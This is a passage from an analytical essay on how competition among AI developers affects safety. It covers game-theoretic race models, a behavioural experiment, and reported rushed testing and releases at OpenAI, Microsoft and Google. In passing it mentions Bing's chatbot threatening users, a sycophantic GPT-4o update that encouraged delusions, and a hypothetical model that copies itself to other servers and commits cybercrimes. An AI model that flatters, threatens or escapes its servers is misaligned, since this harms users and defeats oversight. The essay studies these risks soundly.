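More generally, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% here. Han and colleagues simulated how teams would behave, using a population of 100 players who tended to imitate whoever was doing better. Safety became the usual choice only if p was above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. The 3 appears because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total three times what a safe team wins against the same two rivals. When p is between 33% and 78%, competition makes the teams take risks that leave them all worse off.

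Some players began by working safely, then copied what their opponent had done in the previous round. This kind of strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but here it didn't change the thresholds. Inspections didn't change them either, even when they caught half of all unsafe work, because a team that was caught lost only that round's small benefit.

Safe teams did better and inspections worked better when the finish was very far away. The income from each round then mattered more than the final prize, and safe teams took over if either setbacks or detection were likely enough. This suggests another way copying might reduce safety. If followers copy each new model quickly, the leader earns less from its products before the finish, while the prize for reaching AGI may be just as large. The race then becomes more like the short one, in which the prize outweighs everything else.

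Han and colleagues also concluded that regulation can do harm when p is below 33%, because the teams gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. But they measured welfare by the racers' average payoff. Although their results hold when a setback also hurts the other teams, a low chance of disaster may still be far too high for people outside the race, who have no share in the prize.

These models assume that players pursue their own advantage, either by calculating it or by imitating successful players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race.

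### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources, such as researchers and chips, between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe. In this model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

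When enough firms are in the market, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm might as well try to win.

Suppose, for example, that AGI is equally likely to be safe or to cause a catastrophe. Safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, and a catastrophe is worth −15 to every firm. On average, winning is then worth −2.5 and losing to a rival is worth −7.5. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it is better off by 5 if it wins than if a rival does. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want regulation that slows everyone down.

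In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. A few firms will use part of the extra money to make AGI safer, but if there are many, the extra money makes it more dangerous. Restricting access to chips could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

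The result about more firms assumes that total resources stay the same, which is unlikely when companies join a race to copy a leading system. Google and Meta, for example, brought their own money. Suppose an industry spends $10 billion on AI research, 10% of it on safety. If new entrants raise the total to $30 billion but the share for safety falls to 5%, spending on safety rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, while spending on everything else rises from $9 billion to $28.5 billion. Whether this makes AI safer depends on how much more safety work the more capable systems need.

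Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compared when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain with the timing that would maximise their joint profit. Firms may deploy too early because the first mover has an advantage, or too late because they hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Copying tends to make them similar, so on this account it makes rushed deployment more likely, even though a copier has more to learn from watching its rivals.

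### When safety helps to sell the product

All these models treat safety as a cost, but much of what developers call safety work also makes a product better. Language models sometimes present invented facts as true, so companies are reluctant to use them for important financial work. Trout notes that a developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Competition should therefore increase spending on this kind of safety. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, a precaution that customers will pay for may slow the developer only a little or not at all.

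*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* examines the effects of embarrassing mistakes by AI. In one example, several travel agencies use a provider's AI model in their chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can reduce such mistakes by training the model further on its own data, or it can rely on the provider to do more safety training.

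An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but they are mostly a transfer within the group, so agencies spend more on safety than they would if they acted together to maximise their joint profits. Suppose five agencies sell moderately similar services (0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the training data halves the cost of mistakes. If the provider does little of the safety work, each agency spends about 50% more on safety than the group would choose.

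Adding competitors can reduce each firm's spending on safety, even though competing firms spend more than they would if they agreed on how much to spend. Under the same assumptions, each of the five agencies spends about 17% less than it would if there were only two, because each has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost.

The provider's safety training helps every agency at once, so it is often the cheapest way to reduce mistakes. But the provider may do too little of it, because it has to bargain with each agency over its fee and receives only part of what the improvement is worth. Together, the agencies would gladly pay for more training, but none has a reason to pay for the benefit to the others.

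An extension of the model adds competing providers, who more closely resemble the AI developers in a copying race. Competition lowers their fees but leaves their safety spending unchanged, as long as customers find it hard to switch. If switching is easy, the providers cut their prices until they earn nothing and leave the market. The model covers only ordinary mistakes that more training data can reduce, and it doesn't include a prize for reaching AGI first.

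### The race to the top

Some developers argue that competition could improve safety even when a precaution doesn't directly improve the product. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a costly precaution and shows that it can still make a good product. Customers, job applicants and governments then begin to expect the same from other companies, which adopt the precaution too. Amodei has cited interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a field where rivals followed Anthropic.

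This argument depends on companies copying each other's precautions rather than capabilities. The first company to take a precaution soon loses its advantage, and the argument's supporters welcome this because the whole industry has become safer. The argument is related to OpenAI's old argument for staying at the cutting edge.

Racing can raise spending on safety only if someone who matters to the company notices the precautions and rewards them. Trout's review of the economics of accidents found that firms tend to take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is. A company's reputation can partly make up for this, but less so as the number of competitors grows. People can easily see whether a chatbot makes things up, but not how long its developer spent checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An independent auditor or insurer could make such work more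 visible.

A company that hopes to set an example also has to stay close to the leader, which adds a strong competitor to the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this makes the leader less careful. The company does good overall only if the precautions it spreads outweigh those its presence causes others to drop. Both are hard to measure, and a company that wants to stay in the race has a reason to overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

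#### Who pays for safety research

Copying can also reduce spending on safety research, because a developer pays for the research in advance and the cost is roughly the same however many customers it has. Suppose a new method of preventing accidents costs 10 to develop and would save the industry 30. A developer with the whole market would pay for it. If copying splits the market equally among five developers, each would save only 6, so none would pay, even though the five together would still save 30.

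Developers have less reason to do safety research if others can use the results for free, since each can wait for someone else to do the work. Trout thinks this problem is serious in AI because safety research consists mostly of ideas, which spread easily, and may still require scientific breakthroughs. Rapid copying therefore discourages companies from doing safety research but lets everyone benefit from whatever research they do.

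Competition can also produce too much safety research. When customers see two products as nearly interchangeable, a firm can win many of them with a small improvement in safety, so it may spend more on that improvement than it is worth to society. When the products are very different, firms tend to spend too little. Evidence from other industries is limited. Trout cites one study which found that industries dominated by a few large firms invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

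### Which harms cost a developer money

Trout distinguishes accidents by who suffers and by how often they happen. The examples in the table are Trout's.

| Kind of harm | Example | What gives a developer a reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small, to customers | A customer follows bad advice from a model | Customers leave, and a fix makes the product easier to sell |
| Frequent and small, to outsiders | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work | Mostly lawsuits |
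| Rare and very large, to customers | A coding agent adds a fault that shuts down a core technology platform | Contracts, lawsuits and reputation, but buyers have few past accidents by which to compare developers |
| Rare and very large, to outsiders | A model still being tested copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes | Lawsuits, up to the amount the developer can pay |

The market deals best with the harms in the first row, and competition may even lead developers to spend too much on preventing them. It deals worst with the harms in the last row, because the victims aren't customers who could switch to another developer, and because reducing a small chance of future disaster has little visible benefit now and doesn't make a model sell better. Competition could therefore increase total spending on safety while moving money away from the worst dangers.

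Some evidence suggests that researchers see such an imbalance. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted it to have higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this to mean that catastrophic risks are particularly neglected. This is weak evidence, because the survey measured opinions rather than budgets.

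Liability is supposed to make a developer pay for harm to outsiders. But a company can't lose more than it has, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid this, while many start-ups might have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a lot since then, but the damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to bring a claim.

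Even a company that could pay for an accident may not worry much about having to. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because both believe the race will decide humanity's future. Trout would require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer. That insurer would benefit from safety research whichever developer won, and could require minimum precautions from all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

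A developer's finances also affect how much it spends on safety. A company has reason to be very careful if it mainly fears that an accident will bankrupt it, but it will save on precautions if it mainly fears running out of money. Trout cites studies of other industries that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low profit margins. Trout also thinks most AI start-ups fear falling behind more than they fear a rare disaster. Copying adds to this fear by reducing what they earn from each model. Alphabet can use its advertising income to pay for longer testing, but a start-up may have to release its next model before its investors lose patience.

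## When competing developers would choose to slow down

A start-up that is short of money still has one reason for caution that doesn't depend on customers, courts or insurers, because a large enough catastrophe would put it and all its rivals out of business. If every developer knows this, competitors might slow down without any law or contract requiring it. Armstrong's model leaves out this possibility, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), firms can watch each other and change speed at any moment.

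### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each of the two firms moves at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which stands for safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises as fast as the capability of a firm moving at half speed.

The danger depends only on how capable the leading firm is. A catastrophe cannot happen while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a catastrophe can happen at any time, and the hazard may rise as the gap grows. During a pause, the hazard lasts until the threshold catches up. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

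A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns e^(αA − βB). Its profit grows at rate α when it advances alone at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when only its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both race forever, their profits grow at α − β until a catastrophe ends them. Each firm's future is then worth

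1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

times its current profit. If both advance at speed g instead, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they stay on the threshold and face no danger. Their profits grow more slowly, and each firm's future is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more than racing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4. Racing is worth 0.44 if the hazard is 0.25 and 0.36 if it is 0.75. Pacing and racing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.5.

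This comparison shows which outcome the firms would pick if they could decide together, but each firm controls only its own speed. If both are pacing, one might do better by racing ahead, and if both are racing, neither can get the 0.4 by slowing down alone. A pair of plans is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by changing its own.

### Slowing together and slowing alone

Fudenberg and Koh test two patterns of behavior. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race below the threshold and pace once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader does whatever is best for itself, given that the follower is racing.

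| Hazard | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard.

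The lower limit is the break-even point from the joint comparison, because each firm sees the other's moves at once. If one firm abandons pacing, its rival immediately starts racing too. The first firm never gets a lead, so it can do no better than what each firm gets when both race.

The upper limit is higher because slowing alone costs more than slowing together. In the example, a leader that slows from full speed to half speed gives up 1 in profit growth. If its rival slows too, the leader gets 0.5 back, because the rival erodes its profits more slowly. So when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to end.

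Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader on the threshold with a small lead, 0.2 against 0.1. If the leader expects its rival to always race, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader and pacing until the rival draws level is worth 0.340. If the leader expects the rival to start pacing once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370, although the danger is the same.

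Even a low hazard makes a catastrophe likely if the firms race for long enough. At a constant hazard of 0.25 they race forever, and the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 22% after one unit of time, 63% after four and 92% after ten. They accept this because, at a discount rate of 3, they value profit one unit of time away at 5% of the same profit now. The model also leaves out everyone else's losses, and firms that cared about those would slow down at lower hazards.

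Even a high hazard doesn't guarantee restraint. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader races forever in the pacing profile too, because waiting for safety would mean a long period of danger without growth. With some other values of the rates, firms can cooperate in taking risks. They take turns racing above the threshold while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

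### Why a close follower can make the leader more careful

A follower has no reason to slow down in this model. It adds no danger until it passes the leader, and its progress raises its profit. If it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and would be less inclined to wait at all.

The leader's choice depends on the size of its lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, a leader on the threshold slows down if its lead is smaller than about 0.29 and races forever if it is larger. A leader that slows down gives up growth while its rival catches up, and the larger the lead, the longer it takes before the rival is pacing beside it.

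This is the opposite of what happens in Armstrong's model, where the leader takes fewer precautions as the follower gets closer. In that model the follower can overtake and win everything, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the follower catches up and then slows down too. Copying that narrows the gap could therefore encourage restraint, but only if the hazard is high enough and each firm expects the other to slow down.

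### Hidden progress and slow news

Firms can respond only to progress they can see, and AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. In a variant of the model, each firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, after which it becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger. During that time, a firm that is supposed to be pacing can race unseen and build a lead of (1 − g)L. When its rival finds out, both race at the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until a catastrophe ends the race.

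In the middle range of hazards, pacing can last only if this delay is short. By the paper's formula, with the same example numbers, the longest delay that still allows pacing is 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Pacing can last with any delay if the hazard is above 1, and is impossible even with no delay if it is below 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

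In the model, the cheater's lead lasts because the rival cannot copy it. If followers could reproduce a new AI system within months of its release, a secret lead would be worth less, and a developer would gain less by cheating.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper from July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh assumed instead that the danger comes only from developing more capable systems, so it ends when both firms stop. A firm that has stopped can't start again, and each firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. If firms saw each other's stops immediately, they would always stop eventually, though usually later than a firm without competitors would. When news is slow enough, they may race until a catastrophe is certain, because a firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. In one example, this happens if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average.

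Faster news can also backfire when a firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. In the same example, where the technology is extremely dangerous, two rational firms can still agree to stop on a set date if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time. If news takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If news takes less than about 0.56 units, a firm benefits from stopping first and letting its rival follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even if a larger one would help.

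### Three reasons to hurry

In a November 2026 paper, Gan estimated how much faster competing laboratories go than they would if one rule applied to all of them, and explained why. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It keeps to that share throughout a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A fixed 5% of computing power goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

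Safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the hazard at every later stage. A slower laboratory therefore reaches the dangerous stages better prepared, but spends longer in each. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each laboratory keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Three equally advanced laboratories each have a one-in-three chance of the prize, while a laboratory that is a year ahead of the other two has a 55% chance.

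A laboratory deciding whether to delay by a month weighs three things: impatience, since later profits are worth less; the contest for the prize, since a delay helps its rivals win; and what Gan calls the hazard externality, since a delay also protects the other laboratories. Suppose a month's delay by all three laboratories would cut the cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period, by 0.03. A delay by only one would cut it by 0.01. Because this reduction protects all three, the laboratory that waits bears all the losses from waiting but gets only a third of the protection.

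Let V be the cut in cumulative hazard from a month's delay by everyone. With N laboratories, one that decides for itself accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. A common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff requires only V ≥ r. Gan's numbers are N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5. The common rule then accepts a delay that cuts cumulative hazard by 0.25%, while a racing laboratory requires 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

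If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, an 8.3% cut lowers it to about 73%. A laboratory deciding for itself therefore refuses to wait a month if all three waiting a month would reduce the risk by less than that.

Racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6%. The rule allows capability research only 0.06% of computing power, which almost stops it at first, but progress continues because the laboratories' computing power doubles every six months. If the rule may delay the end of the period by at most a year, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

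These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers them "for the sake of example" and stresses how uncertain they are. The 69 months and the 6% follow from these inputs and Gan's own assumptions about computing, safety research and the prize.

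#### How much the contest matters

The table gives the chance of catastrophe with and without each of the two forces that separate racing laboratories from the common rule.

| | A head start helps win the prize | A head start doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory counts only its share of the hazard it adds | 75% | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all of the hazard it adds | 33% | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to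 every private gain from speed, including the prize.

The contest's large share also comes partly from how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, then chose κ to match. Impatience and the externality together account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the contest has to account for the rest. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's share fell to 69% if the contest is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%.

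### One laboratory's restraint, and the White House accord

One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of the one achieved when the same limit binds all three. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the limit would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

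Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race even if it became law, because each laboratory would still be free to choose its speed and just as eager to win the prize.

The accord could still make the race less dangerous if the audits led to more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would all move their remaining computing from customers to capability research. A common rule on speed with the same safety share would lower the chance to 4.1%. Gan doesn't estimate whether audits would increase safety work.

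### If every finding is shared at once

Gan's most surprising result is that publishing every capability finding immediately removes the contest, because nobody can get ahead. Gan calls this open source in its ideal form, and it goes much further than releasing a model's weights.

Sharing findings also removes the hazard externality. When one of the three laboratories keeps its findings private, doing enough extra research to succeed a month sooner adds a third of the hazard that would result if all three sped up by a month. When all three share, the same research adds just as much hazard but brings success forward by only a third of a month, for all of them. The laboratory then gets a third of the gain for a third of the hazard, which is the same trade-off the industry as a whole faces. In Gan's scenario, the laboratories slow down to the common rule's pace without anyone making them.

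The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning in a proposal that would require companies to devote perhaps a quarter of their computing to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company would have little reason to secretly use this computing for capability research, because it would pay the full cost and its competitors would share the benefit.

Gan attaches several conditions to the result. Late publication or private research would again give laboratories a reason to hurry. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. Someone would have to check that laboratories weren't holding anything back. The result determines only the average amount of research, not which laboratory does it.

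Copying as it happens now meets almost none of these conditions. A follower usually gets a model's abilities months late, and without the methods behind them. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months between American and Chinese models. By Gan's formula, a lead of that length over two evenly matched rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 46%. If copying takes seven months, the first month of a lead is worth as much as it would be without copying. Evenly matched laboratories would still want to get ahead, although each might also be tempted to free-ride.

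Delayed copying could still slow the race by making a lead less valuable. If a head start mattered half as much for winning the prize, the laboratories in Gan's model would spend 8% of their computing on capability research instead of 50%. The takeoff period would last 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. Cutting the prize from half of what is at stake to a quarter would have about the same effect.

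But copying can also bring in new competitors, which has the opposite effect. With four laboratories instead of three, each races as fast as it can, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. If copying both added a fourth laboratory and halved the value of a head start, a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by at least about 5.8%, compared with 8.3% for three laboratories without copying. In that case, the reduced value of a head start would outweigh the effect of the extra competitor. Nobody has measured either effect, so the extra competitor could matter more in practice.

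### What the results depend on

The main results in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* are for two firms, but they note that immediate news of a firm stopping would also limit how far a larger group goes, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and stop too. This requires every firm to watch all the others, which gets harder as copying brings in more firms.

Gan's result that laboratories race harder when there are more of them assumes that a newcomer doesn't add to the industry's total hazard if everyone keeps the same research share. If each newcomer instead adds its own full hazard, laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories. This agrees with what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found for a fixed pool of resources, although Gan's newcomers bring their own computing.

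In both models, safety progress is largely independent of what the developers do. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. If it rises faster, firms give up less growth by keeping to it, so they are more willing to pace. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one limit from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. But safety researchers may need the newest models to make progress, in which case a pause would also slow the threshold's rise and so be less valuable.

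In Gan's model, delay helps because laboratories learn about safety every month, even during a pause. Without that learning, going slowly would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. If safety research were 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the laboratories responded by racing faster.

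The two models also differ on when the danger ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lasts as long as the frontier is above the safety threshold, so a firm can't escape it by going faster. Gan assumes that it ends when AI surpasses human scientists, perhaps because such an AI, if still under control, can help make its successors safe. This gives laboratories a reason to get through the takeoff period quickly. If that period lasts 9 or 12 months at full speed instead of 18, and a head start matters as much as before, they spend all the computing they can on capability research. Each month is then so dangerous that finishing sooner makes up for more of the lost preparation.

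## How precautions have held up under competition

In Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, firms always work out their best move exactly. Real people and companies don't, so the models need to be checked against real behavior. One experiment has put volunteers into a race of this kind, and there are several years of evidence about how AI companies behave with a rival close behind.

### An experiment with paired players

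Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race in *To regulate or not* into a game and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired volunteers online and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival moved safely, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival didn't. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

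As in the original model, a setback wiped out a player's earnings, and its risk rose in proportion to the share of unsafe moves. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The table shows how many points a player could expect from nine rounds, the average length of a race under these rules.

| The player's moves and the rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
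|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always moves safely, and even in the riskiest group it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Being slightly less careful than the rival therefore brings a large advantage, whatever the maximum risk.

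Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players moved unsafely about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured by offering a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members moved unsafely 64% of the time, so a very low risk may have made people less careful. But the groups took part in different months and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

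In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, all from the second round onward, players moved unsafely more often if their rival had just done so. The researchers looked for such patterns after their predictions had failed, so this one is more likely to be a fluke. For a player who had moved safely in the last round and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of moving unsafely, the chance was about 65% if the rival had just moved unsafely. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure was only 57%, and the association narrowly missed statistical significance.

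The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just moved safely, the player who was behind was more likely to move unsafely next, but this result barely reached statistical significance. Among players who had just moved unsafely, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do it again. A simpler analysis that combined these situations also found that players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe moves.

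#### What the game can say about firms

The experiment gives some evidence that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, even when each would suffer from its own setback. It can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people who worked alone.

In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and a player who loses the race can't have one at all. This describes a company embarrassed by a faulty product fairly well, but it poorly describes an AI catastrophe, which would also harm rivals and people who had no part in the race. A developer might be more careful than the players were out of concern for those people, or less careful because others would bear some of the damage.

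The game also doesn't allow copying. A player who is behind can catch up only by taking risks, whereas a real follower can distil the leader's model or hire its staff. Copying may therefore relieve some of the pressure on followers to skip precautions. It adds to the pressure on the leader, but the experiment gives little guidance on that effect because its results for players who were ahead are mixed.

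### Chatbots released in a hurry

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it began to offer Claude to customers, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Competition removed a reason for waiting but did not make Anthropic skip a test. By its own account, Anthropic held Claude back while it might have been the first to show the public such a system, and stopped holding back once OpenAI had shown one.

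Fear of rivals may also have hastened ChatGPT's release. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had ordered staff in November 2022 to prepare a chatbot, partly because some of them worried that other companies would release one first. ChatGPT came out 13 days after the order. But OpenAI took longer with GPT-4, a much more capable model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before announcing it in March 2023.

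Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. The new Bing insulted and threatened some users, and within ten days Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users before the February launch, without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

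Google offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, its head of AI told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. In January 2023, the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take and create a "green lane" for quicker fairness and ethics reviews. In April, the newspaper reported that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard, and that their director had then changed the document and removed the recommendation. The director said the changes corrected mistaken assumptions and that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether an experimental product went ahead.

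Google probably would not have changed its approach without ChatGPT, since nothing else of that size happened to the company in those weeks. It is less clear what Google gave up, because its earlier caution had protected its reputation and advertising business as well as the public, and Bard's known faults were mostly wrong answers.

Other cuts from this period are harder to blame on the race. In March 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Microsoft had dismissed the last members of a team that helped product designers apply its ethical principles. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven by October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the final cut was part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. Microsoft kept its main office for responsible AI. But a recording from October 2022 suggests that the race also contributed, because a manager told the team that senior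 executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

### Testing times in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened the day after the launch, so competition with Google may have shortened the tests.

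The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some people testing o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, had less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and was confident that it still tested the most dangerous abilities thoroughly. METR, which tested o3 before its release, said it had relatively little time compared with an earlier model.

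These figures, which fall from six months to a week to a few days, don't all measure the same thing. The six months for GPT-4 were most of the time between training and release, the week for GPT-4o was for one set of tests, and the few days for o3 were how long some testers had access. OpenAI was also releasing models more often by 2025, and many of them resembled models it had already tested.

Calendar time is a rough guide to testing effort. OpenAI said testers had spent 5,000 hours trying to make GPT-5 misbehave before its release in August 2025. A team of 125 people could do that in one 40-hour week. But more people can't always make up for lost weeks, because some faults appear only after testers have learned how a model behaves and built new tests for it.

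A longer test also helps only if the company acts on the results. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised absurd ideas and encouraged some users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because automated tests looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had a commercial motive in wanting to please its users, but there is no sign that a particular rival's release pushed it to go ahead.

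### Models released before their safety reports

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. Outsiders need this document at release, while they can still object, but several companies published theirs late.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | August 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | February 2025 | 3 weeks |
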